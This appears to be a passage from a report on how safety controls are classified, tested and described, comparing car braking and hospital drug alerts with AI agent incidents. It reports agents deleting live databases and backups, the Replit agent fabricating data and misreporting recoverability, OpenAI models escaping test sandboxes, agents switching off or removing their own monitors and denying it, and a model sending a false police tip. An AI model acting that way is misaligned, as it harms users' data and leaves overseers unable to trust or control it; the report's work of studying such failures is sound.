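The assumption may be slightly wrong, because Cicchino found that cars with both warning and braking were hit from behind 20% more often, perhaps because they stop more suddenly. If that were true of the cars in the PARTS data, the real reduction would be about 39%. However, NHTSA reports that a separate analysis using actual mileage found a 50% reduction, compared with 48% for the usual method, so any bias is probably small in newer cars.

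Researchers also knew only whether a car had a system, not whether the driver had left it on, which matters more for warnings that annoy people. Leslie and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that relatively few drivers used lane departure warnings. In their data, the warning alone reduced the number of cars running off the road by 8%, and the warning with steering assistance reduced it by 17%. The 2025 PARTS study found no significant effect from the warning alone and a reduction of only about 5% with steering assistance, so a system that takes action doesn't necessarily bring a large benefit.

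Advisory systems worked better when drivers were reversing. Rear cameras reduced reversing crashes in GM cars by 32%. The reduction was 41% with parking alerts, 59% with alerts about crossing traffic, and 83% with automatic braking. Each system generally included the simpler ones. A driver backing out slowly probably has more time to respond than one approaching stopped traffic at speed.

A preventive control also depends on its detector. In the 2025 study, automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists reduced crashes with them by only 9%. Ordinary automatic braking was less effective in the dark, on wet roads, on curves and when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) found cars with automatic braking overrepresented in rear-end crashes on curves and wintry roads, and among older drivers. Poor conditions can make it harder for both the driver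 and the braking system to avoid a crash, so their failures are unlikely to be independent.

Track tests predicted some of these differences, as models that failed the US government's braking tests also prevented fewer crashes on the road. Braking has improved, from a 46% reduction in 2015–2017 models to 52% in 2021–2023 models. US regulators have decided to require both functions, according to IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance*, but are seeking to extend the deadline to 2031.

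### Drug alerts in hospitals and clinics

When doctors enter a prescription, software may warn that the drug is dangerous for that patient, but the doctor can usually override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) notes that many studies have found frequent overrides. The override rate alone doesn't show what has gone wrong, because doctors override both useless warnings and important ones. Some researchers have therefore reviewed patients' records to judge whether the overrides were justified.

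*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined warnings about drug interactions in US primary care clinics that had already removed many unimportant warnings. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covered warnings about drugs that can be unsafe for people with poor kidney function. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covered all drug warnings at two Saudi hospitals.

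| Alerts | Number | Overrides | Reviewed overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions, US primary care | 24,849 | 60% | 68% of 496 |
| Kidney-related, outpatients | 4,120 | 78% | 29% of 289 |
| All types, two Saudi hospitals | 4,446,730 | 95% | No overall figure |

Doctors accepted 40 out of every 100 interaction alerts, overrode about 41 with good reason and overrode about 19 without one. They accepted 22 out of every 100 kidney alerts, overrode about 23 with good reason and overrode about 55 without one. These are rough estimates, partly because reviewers of the interaction alerts looked only at the doctors who overrode the most. If a hospital turned the interaction alerts into blocks, it would stop about two justified prescriptions for each unjustified one. Blocking would make more sense for the kidney alerts, though it would still stop many patients from getting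 drugs they needed.

Frequent alerts seem to make overriding more common. Doctors who received more than 20 kidney alerts in three years overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among the rest. The doctors who overrode most often were slightly less likely to be right, which fits better with habit than with the possibility that they treated more kidney patients and knew when a warning didn't apply. The Saudi hospitals produced more than three alerts for every drug ordered for an inpatient. For 37.7%, nobody recorded a reason for the override, so the hospitals can't tell from their own logs whether the doctor disagreed with the alert or never read it. Reviewers most often judged overrides inappropriate when they involved allergies.

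### Comparison with the trials

In both the trials and the field records, stopping an action was usually more effective than warning about it. Clinicians in Strom's trial dropped far more risky orders when they met a hard stop, and automatic braking prevented more crashes than warnings did. Low compliance with alerts also seems normal outside trials, since doctors accepted 5% of them in the Saudi hospitals and 22% in the kidney study.

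The Kenyan trial is an exception, since clinicians at least partly followed most of the red alerts. The tool analyzed the whole clinical note and its advice was usually sound, whereas many drug alerts are much cruder. People may comply more when alerts are usually right, but the clinicians may also have complied more because they knew they were being studied.

Mistaken blocks look more harmful in the hospital trial than in cars, because Strom's hard stop delayed necessary treatment, while mistaken braking lasts only a moment. But unnecessary braking doesn't appear in crash reports unless it causes a crash, so the car studies provide little evidence about false alarms.

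The records also differ in how well they reveal misses. Anthropic knew how many dangerous commands its testers had seen, because it had planted them. OpenAI had no such total for its long-running model. Police report serious rear-end crashes whether or not the brakes came on, so car researchers can count failures without relying on the braking system. The refund shop could get a similar independent check by comparing its refunds with a count of the lamps in its warehouse.

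## What incident reports show about each kind of control

Incident reports often show how several controls behaved during a single event. Field records rarely do, though they can cover millions of alerts or crashes. For every incident, we can ask which kinds of control were present, which of them acted, how long each took, and what harm remained.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing Replit's coding agent under a "code and action freeze", which meant that nothing in the live system was to change. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), the agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

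The freeze was an advisory control rather than a preventive one, because the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that the agent also disregarded a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked", but this explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong, since the agent was also mistaken about whether Replit could restore the data, which was much easier to check.

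The agent claimed that the data could not be recovered. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that Lemkin seemed to believe this, although Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. According to Vanlightly, Lemkin then ran the rollback against the agent's advice and got the data back. A Replit spokesperson, quoted in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, confirmed that saved checkpoints had reversed the deletion and that the agent had "hallucinated" its answer.

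Replit therefore had a working recovery control, and bad advice nearly kept the user from trying it. The company responded by making the agent search the documentation before answering such questions. This should make a correct answer more likely, but the user still has to rely on the agent that caused the damage. A refund shop could avoid the problem by keeping its instructions for reversing refunds where staff can find them without asking the agent.

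Lemkin also said that the agent had fabricated reports and user data. Invented records can hide missing ones from a monitor that only counts the rows in a database. The rollback, like restoring any snapshot, also erases work done since the checkpoint.

### Backups lost with the data at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder, Jeremy Crane, reported that Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single request. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*.

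Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the version of Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. It was trying to fix an unrelated problem and treated deletion as a reasonable step. Several controls could have stopped it or softened the result, but each had a gap:

| Control | What Railway offered | Why it did not help at first |
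|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Access tokens limited to one project | The token that the agent found gave access to the whole account |
| Delayed deletion | A 48-hour wait, with an undo button, on the website | Requests sent by software took effect at once |
| Customer backups | Copies at intervals the customer chose | The same request deleted them |
| Disaster backups | Copies in another location | Customers could not restore these themselves |

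Railway concedes that its set-up process did not make it obvious which token to choose. It had already built the right control for this mistake, delayed deletion, but coverage was incomplete. The delay applied only to deletions made through the website, which the agent did not use.

The backups were lost along with the data, in a common-cause failure. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), a summary of Crane's post, explains that Railway kept both in the same storage volume and that one sentence in its documentation said so. The newest backup PocketOS could still use was three months old. Daily copies stored this way can replace a corrupted file, but they don't help when a command deletes the copies too.

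Crane raised the alarm publicly within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. On 27 April, about three days after the deletion, Crane announced that Railway had recovered it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* describes the recovery as apparently complete. The agent's request couldn't reach the disaster backups, which is probably why the data could be recovered. The deletion still disrupted PocketOS and its customers, including through an outage that lasted 30 hours according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

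Faster detection would only have reduced the waiting here, because the deletion took nine seconds and even OpenAI's 35-second shutdown would have been too slow to stop it. Railway now also applies the 48-hour wait to requests from software and to the backups. An agent could still make the same mistake, but the customer would have two days to undo it.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in August 2012 because its automated trading system sent unwanted orders for about 45 minutes. The case didn't involve an AI agent, but it is unusually well documented because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, investigated it. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

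The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a trading failure that followed a routine software update. Knight was installing new code on the eight servers of its router, the system that sent orders to stock exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still had an old trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. On 1 August 2012, orders meant for the new code activated the old function instead. A change in 2005 had disabled the part that stopped the function when an order was complete, so it kept trading. It produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

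| Function | What Knight had | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Checks on orders before they reached the router, and a limit on prices | Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and the price limit did not cover orders received before the market opened |
| Detective | 97 automatic emails that named the error | Nobody acted on them |
| Detective | A screen that showed the firm's positions | Senior staff saw the positions growing, but the screen showed no limits and lagged behind events |
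| Containment | A $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up | The limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders |
| Recovery | Removal of the new code | The problem got worse |

The first email went out at about 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. The software completed the first three steps from recording an event to acting on it, and then the process stopped. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses if it had made the emails part of its monitoring, or if a second technician had checked the installation.

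Detection was no longer the main problem after the market opened, because senior staff noticed the positions right away. But Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and its engineers looked for the cause while the router went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Restoring an earlier state usually helps only if that state was sound. Here the earlier code contained the fault, so those servers began to send unwanted orders too.

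A working limit could have contained nearly all of this. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the account's $2 million limit. If they grew at a steady rate, an automatic stop at that limit would have taken effect in about a second. It might also have interrupted legitimate trading, because the account held positions from other sources. But even a limit 100 times higher would have taken effect within a minute and a half. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it knew how to build one.

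Knight had also installed the code in stages, starting on 27 July. This did not reveal the fault because the orders that activated the old function did not arrive until 1 August. A gradual release can only expose problems that occur under the conditions of its early stages.

Knight had missed these gaps in its own reviews. Compliance staff had listed the firm's controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 a trading desk had lost nearly $7.5 million after it mistakenly used test data in live trading. Knight fixed that system without considering whether other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC fined the firm $12 million.

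### Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a containment failure in July, when models in internal cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's usual monitors were not running on those tests. Staff had investigated an alert in June and advised that the run did not need to stop.

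*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 20 September, monitoring flagged an agent about 12 minutes after it first contacted an outside service, and a staff member acknowledged the alert three minutes later. The automatic stop did not work, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

In October, an OpenAI agent switched off a monitor's alerts. The monitor kept recording, but its warnings reached nobody. Three days later, another agent removed a monitor and denied it. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that OpenAI detected each case the same day, but that neither met the severity threshold for an automatic stop.

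During an automated test at Anthropic on 18 July, a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News (*Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*).

| Incident | From start to detection | From detection to stop |
|---|---|---|
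| Knight Capital, August 2012 | Almost immediate once trading began | About 45 minutes |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Within 10 minutes | Already over |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 11 days | OpenAI began stopping the tests the same day |
| OpenAI, 20 September 2026 | 12 minutes | About 2.5 hours |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 72 days | Anthropic stopped the test process on discovery |

Most of the delay at Knight Capital, and at OpenAI in September, came after someone had noticed the problem, so a faster monitor would have done little to help. At Anthropic, almost all of the delay came before anyone noticed. The tip took only a moment to send, but the process that produced it remained in use for ten weeks, and any later run could have caused a similar problem.

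The advisory control in the Anthropic case had a gap in its wording. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The police website's own control limited the harm by marking the model's false tip as spam, and the tip never reached an investigator. Officials did not explain why it was marked, so this may have been luck.

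Notification adds a further delay, during which the people affected can't protect themselves or correct their records. Philadelphia police were notified nine days after Anthropic's discovery. In a separate case, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian medical services portal on 18 June. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government 30 days later.

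In its technical report on the July failure, OpenAI concludes that controls must be "independent of one another across threat prevention, detection, and mitigation". The July case supports this, because several layers were missing for the same reason. OpenAI had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all of its internal tests, so the tests lacked the usual standing instructions, automatic review of actions, and monitors. The October cases involved a different kind of dependence. If an agent can edit the software that contains its own monitor, a single misjudgement can cause harm and prevent anyone from hearing about it.

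OpenAI has since tried to separate its layers of control. After the September event, it added blocks at two levels, either of which should be enough to prevent a repeat. After the October cases, it changed its automatic reviewer to detect attempts to disable monitoring and stop the work. It is still developing a system that would end any job lacking the monitoring required for that type of work. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, so these changes address a problem that extends beyond two agents.

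### What cases can and cannot establish

One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. When Crane reported the PocketOS deletion, Railway's chief executive replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". Cases can also show the order in which controls failed, and so where one more control might have stopped the incident. At Knight, a second technician could have stopped it before the market opened, or an automatic limit could have afterwards.

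But incident reports can't show how often controls succeed, because nobody counts the occasions when nothing went wrong. Suppose that in a million sessions, users tell coding agents to leave a live database alone. There will be 100 failures if agents disobey once in 10,000 sessions, and 10,000 failures if they disobey once in 100. A single famous failure like Replit's could have happened at either rate.

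The missing cases also distort comparisons between kinds of control. A preventive control that works leaves no incident to report, and a loss that a containment control keeps under a cap is rarely reported. But somebody detected every published incident. Incident reports therefore probably make prevention and containment look less effective than they are, and detection more effective.

Claims about what would have prevented an incident need similar caution. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. An alert would have helped only if staff had responded by stopping the tests, which they had not done in June.

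The quality of the evidence also varies. The SEC could examine Knight's internal procedures and emails, but most of what is known about the Replit and PocketOS cases comes from customers' posts and from companies with products to defend. Summaries can go out of date. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, lists "significant data loss", although Railway later recovered the data.

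AI companies largely choose which of their internal incidents to disclose. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it had not made public an incident in which its agents wrote to outside websites. The day before, independent researchers had published a report on roughly 17,000 posts they had found on a long-dormant German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI then promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Outsiders also helped reveal the July failure, since Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own models.

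The number of incidents a company publishes depends on how its systems behave, how hard it looks for incidents and how much it is willing to reveal. Anthropic found its unauthorised-access cases by searching old transcripts, and a company that never ran such a search would have had none to report. OpenAI has already notified dozens of outside organisations about agents that bypassed security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems. It expects its review to take months, so its count will probably rise even if its agents behave no worse.

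## How controls are described, and what a description should say

Customers, auditors and regulators can rarely test an AI system's controls themselves, so they depend on the developer's description. An accurate description can still mislead. Anthropic had published detailed results for its classifiers against biological weapons, but those classifiers did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The published error rates therefore did not apply to those chats.

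In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that reviews its internal coding agents' sessions after they end. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that the system covered "standard internal deployments". Four months later, models escaped from cybersecurity tests on which OpenAI's usual monitors were not running. Those tests were presumably not "standard", but only readers who already knew about them could have recognised that the description excluded them.

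### Counting safeguards in the research literature

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources, including papers, security advisories and incident reports, on attacks against AI agents. It identified 284 attacks and 452 safeguards, and assigned each safeguard one type.

| Type | Examples | Safeguards | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Input checks, lists of allowed tools | 247 | 54.6% |
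| Detective | Scanners, detectors for prompt injection | 141 | 31.2% |
| Containment | Sandboxes, least privilege, human approval | 48 | 10.6% |
| Corrective | Cleaning a memory, rolling back a software component | 14 | 3.1% |
| Recovery | Revoking access, notifying the people affected | 2 | 0.4% |

The counts depend heavily on the definitions. Truong-Le and colleagues file human approval under containment, but it is preventive in form under this report's definitions. They have no advisory type, and they count "instruction hierarchies", which tell a model whose instructions to put first, as preventive even though a model can fail to follow them. Their corrective and recovery types, which together roughly match recovery in this report, contain 16 safeguards, or 3.5%.

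The review's definitions put logging and audit trails under recovery, but its results list audit logging among the detective controls. If many of the 141 detective safeguards are logs, applying the definitions strictly would raise the number of recovery controls well above two.

Two people coded the sources independently before a final decision on each disagreement. One found 412 safeguards and the other 218, with only 172 in common. The coders' choices of type could be compared for 165 of the shared safeguards, and the coders agreed on 69% of these. By chance alone, they would have agreed on a little under half, because so many safeguards are preventive. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.41. Another team following the same rules would therefore probably get different totals.

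Even so, the gap between 247 and 16 is probably too wide for coding differences to explain. The choice of sources may explain it better. Truong-Le and colleagues searched for malicious attacks and excluded ordinary model errors, so their review left out accidents like the PocketOS deletion, where backups matter most. The counts reflect what attack researchers write about, and a company's systems could have a very different mix of controls.

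The review also recorded 660 links between an attack and a safeguard that a source had connected with it. Researchers had tested 278 of these links. Protection was strong in 32 cases, partial in 107 and limited in 139. "Strong" means that the attack rarely succeeded under the conditions tested, and "limited" means that the protection was weak, indirect or easily broken. Only about 5% of all the links had a test showing strong protection.

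An untested safeguard may still work well. Tests may also make safeguards look worse than they are, because some come from papers that introduce a new attack, and researchers presenting an attack have a reason to show that existing defences fail. For example, the AgentPoison paper introduced an attack that plants text in an agent's reference documents, and tested two defences against it. One filters text and the other rewords the query, and both gave limited protection. Someone who promotes a new defence has the opposite incentive. A developer who writes that a filter "addresses" an attack has usually not shown that the filter stops it.

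### The same control under different labels

Security catalogues also disagree about labels. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists 23 controls for systems with several agents and labels 15 preventive and 8 detective. None is labelled containment or recovery, so isolation between agents counts as preventive, although its stated objective is to keep a failure in one agent from spreading to others. FINOS also labels as detective a control that keeps users from retrieving documents they are not authorised to see, although that control is preventive. Each entry includes two assessment requirements, so an auditor can check more than the label.

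Agentic Threat Modeling's *Mitigation Catalog* is organised by the seven layers of MAESTRO, a framework for analysing threats to AI agents. Within each layer, it sorts controls into preventive, detective, corrective and deterrent. It lists hard spending limits as deterrent controls, which discourage people from attempting an attack. A visible limit might discourage a thief, but it would not have discouraged the accounting agent that made 15,000 paid calls over a corrupted record. A limit would have stopped that agent only because the service refused the next call. The catalogue separately lists a "circuit breaker", which halts an agent that exceeds its spending limit, as a corrective control.

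| Control | Truong-Le and colleagues | FINOS | Agentic Threat Modeling | Function as defined here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing or isolation | Containment | Preventive | Preventive | Containment |
| Least privilege | Containment | Preventive | Preventive | Containment |
| Logging | Recovery or detective | Detective | All four types | Detective, if something checks the log and reports what it finds |

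Logging appears under all four types in the MAESTRO catalogue because the entries serve different purposes. A log of prompts helps staff find attacks, a log that nobody can alter prevents tampering, a duplicate log lets staff rebuild a damaged one, and a log that everyone knows about may discourage misuse. Each label is defensible, but a developer who says only "we have logging" hasn't specified which of these it has.

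GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, avoids the problem by leaving out functional labels. It lists what an agent can do, what could go wrong and what might help. For unauthorised transactions, it suggests having a person validate high-impact transactions, logging the requests that led to each transaction, and running fraud detection on the agent's decisions. For files that an agent might overwrite or delete, its suggestions include asking the user to confirm and keeping a separate copy of the originals. It also suggests keeping a second copy of a database and leaving that copy unchanged until a set time has passed.

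Grouping controls by harm suits a shop that knows which harm it fears, because the options for that harm appear together. But the shop could pick the log, the cheapest of the three options for transactions, and believe it had dealt with the risk, because nothing in the list shows that a log does not stop a payment. A catalogue that grouped controls by harm and labelled each one by function would be more useful than one that did only one of these.

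### What developers disclose about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what developers had published about 30 widely used agents by the end of 2025. It had eight safety fields for each agent, and 135 of the 240 entries were empty. The share of empty entries was 66% for business platforms, 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 44% for chat assistants. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields.

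| What the public documents show | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No guardrails documented | 9 |
| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No monitoring of usage, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |
| No results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |

A control may exist even if its entry is empty, because Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and did not test the agents. They wrote "none found" when they found nothing and "none" only when they could confirm that something was absent. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents. The index shows that, for most agents, a careful customer could not have learned whether a control existed or how well it worked.

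Some disclosures leave questions open. HubSpot had a security firm try to break into Breeze, its platform on which businesses build agents, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it, so a description that mentions only the default leaves out the case in which nobody is watching. On some business platforms, the only way to stop one agent is to stop them all or withdraw the deployment, which a shop might hesitate to do over one suspicious refund.

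Responsibility is also unclear on these platforms. The company that runs the platform can't anticipate every use, and the business that builds an agent on it can't inspect the underlying model. Each may assume the other has dealt with a risk. Seven of the 13 business agents offered guardrail options but had no documented sandbox, so customers would have had to decide which to turn on without knowing what would limit the damage if they chose badly.

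### An outside review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes far more than most developers, and it lets outsiders review some of its claims. In August 2026 it reported a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for the evaluator METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

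Their best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

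A rating can therefore be right even if part of the argument for it is weak. If the risk is low because the model's capabilities are limited, it may not stay low with the next model, even if every safeguard stays the same. A customer who read only "low" might attribute the rating to the monitoring, which the reviewers doubted.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions. METR changed no conclusions after receiving Anthropic's comments, and it expects different terms for future reviews.

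Reviews can also improve what a company publishes. In May 2026, METR (2026) released a review of another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, on the danger that models might automate AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies because they don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that evidence could confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. This is a serious problem for an overall rating such as "low", but less so for a claim about one control, since an outsider with access can check whether a monitor covers a certain kind of job or how long a shutdown takes.

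### What the EU's AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act requires documentation for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates when the duties start to apply: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

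The relevant duties are in Articles 11 to 15 and Annex IV. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) has published the Act with the recent changes marked.

- **Documentation:** Before selling a system, the provider must describe how people will oversee it and what unintended outcomes are foreseeable. The file must include dated and signed test reports.
- **Logging:** The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
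- **Oversight:** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. The provider must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output.
- **Fail-safe measures:** The system must be resilient to errors and faults. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this, but does not make any particular plan compulsory.

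According to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment also simplifies documentation for smaller companies.

These duties would fill many of the gaps in the AI Agent Index, at least for high-risk systems, although much of the file is for regulators rather than the public. But a provider could probably comply without stating how long a stop takes or which actions bypass a control. The EU's standards committee is still working on the detailed standards, which could require both.

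The refund agent is probably not a high-risk system, so the shop would not need to prepare this file. But since 2 August 2026, companies that provide chatbots have had to tell people they are dealing with AI. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents they studied disclose by default that they are AI, though they collected this information before the duty applied.

### A one-paragraph description

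A buyer can't check a claim like "The refund agent has robust guardrails." A useful description of a control can be short, but it needs ten pieces of information. Leaving out any of them can hide the kind of gap that has caused trouble elsewhere.

| Item | What to state | A gap it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Advisory, detective, preventive, containment or recovery | A "freeze" that the agent is free to ignore |
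| Harm | The event that the control should prevent, reveal, limit or repair | A cap that limits total losses but allows each wrongful refund below it |
| Trigger | What makes the control act | An automatic stop with a threshold too high for the events that occur |
| Action without a person | What the control does by itself | Error emails that change nothing until someone reads them |
| Coverage | Which actions pass through it, and which do not | Chats on which a classifier never ran |
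| Known bypasses | The classes of harm that get past it | Dangerous changes made by editing a file instead of running a command |
| Behaviour when it breaks | Whether actions continue, and who finds out | A monitor whose alerts an agent has switched off, as happened at OpenAI in October 2026 |
| Response time | The time from the start of harm until it stops | A 35-second shutdown that follows an hour of review |
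| Owner | The person or role that maintains the control and can act on it | An alert sent to someone who has left |
| Evidence | The test, its result, who ran it and when | A miss rate measured before the last model update |

A developer who doesn't know something should write "unknown" in the description instead of leaving it out. The AI Agent Index's distinction between "none found" and "none" is useful here too, because a control with no known bypasses may be very strong, or nobody may have looked for any.

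For the shop's payment check, with invented results, the paragraph might read:

> The payment check is a preventive control against card refunds that the shop does not owe. Whenever the agent calls the card payment tool, the check refuses any refund that has no matching order or exceeds what the customer paid. It decides automatically within one second, before any money moves. It covers all card refunds but no store credit, which accounts for about 10% of wrongful refunds. It misses false claims about genuine orders because it has no access to warehouse records. If it breaks, card refunds stop and the payments team receives an alert. The payments manager owns it. On 2 November 2026, the shop's security team planted 200 wrongful card refunds. The check stopped 160 and missed 40, all of which were false claims about genuine orders.

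The overall miss rate in the test was 20%, but the check missed every false claim about a genuine order and caught everything else. The 20% therefore reflects only how many such claims the testers planted. Results for each class of bypass are more informative than an average.

The log monitor needs its own paragraph:

> The log monitor is a detective control against repeated wrongful refunds to one card. It emails the night shift when a card receives more than three refunds in a day, but it cannot block the card or stop the agent. It reads only the card refund log. A fraudster who uses several cards can get past it. If it crashes, refunds continue and no alerts arrive, so staff send a test case through it every evening. The head of customer service owns it. In a drill on 9 November 2026, the alert arrived after 15 minutes and staff stopped the agent two hours later. Its miss rate is unknown.

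These two paragraphs show a manager where to start, though they don't make the agent safer themselves. Neither control covers store credit, and the night shift is slow to act. The shop could fix both problems without buying a better detector.

A control's description should be checked against how the control behaves. An auditor can test a coverage claim by comparing the control's log with an independent record of what the agent did, as guardscope does with the operating system's record. The MAESTRO catalogue recommends a similar check for missing log entries. The auditor can also run a drill to test the response time, and switch the control off in a copy of the system to see whether actions continue without it. Owners should update the description whenever the model, its tools or its permissions change.

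The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 guidance on evaluating safeguards against misuse follows a similar order for a whole set of controls. A developer states what the safeguards must achieve, lists them, gathers evidence, plans how to reassess them after release, and then argues that all this is sufficient. The last step makes the result similar to a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

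Besides describing each monitor, a safety case for monitoring would have to show that the monitors together cover every kind of job the agents do, that staff act on alerts before serious harm occurs, and that an agent cannot disable the monitors. It would also need an estimate of what the monitors miss. OpenAI's replay of earlier misbehaviour would be useful evidence, but it could not provide that estimate.

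### Publishing bypasses without giving instructions

A list of known bypasses might help attackers. For example, a fraudster who reads the payment check's description learns to make false claims about genuine orders and ask for store credit. Developers have some reason to keep such details private, especially for controls against weapons or cyberattacks, where one success could do great harm.

A developer can publish the class of bypass and give the details only to assessors. For example, it could write that "some harmful requests get through when the user spreads them over several messages", which lets customers know the filter is weak against long conversations without giving them a working attack. Truong-Le and colleagues took this approach in their review, which classifies 284 attacks but leaves out working attack text, live addresses, credentials and step-by-step instructions. Anthropic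 did something similar with its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It published a redacted version and, according to METR (2026), gave the evaluator an unredacted one along with other material.

Sometimes naming the class of gap is enough to show people how to exploit it. If the shop announces that nobody checks refunds under $20, a fraudster knows to keep claims below that amount. The shop could publish "some small refunds skip the check" and give the figure only to its auditor, but even this invites people to try small claims. In that case the shop should close the gap or cap the total refunded without a check, because customers and former staff may discover the gap anyway.

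Agents may also read the descriptions. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's internal coding agents can inspect the documentation and code behind safeguards. A developer who writes down exactly what a monitor misses should therefore keep that version where the monitored agent cannot read it.

Giving details to assessors works only if the public can trust the assessors. Readers of a review need to know what the assessor saw, who paid, and whether the company could block or change the result. Without that information, "independently assessed" would be as vague as "robust". METR's October review states whether the company could block or change its result.

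### Controls with more than one job

Many controls are also hard to classify because they serve more than one function. The hourly refund cap prevents the refund that would exceed it and contains the total loss. A classifier can block one action, report it to staff and switch the agent off after repeated blocks. When Truong-Le and colleagues' coders disagreed about a safeguard's type, each may sometimes have been right about a different part of it.

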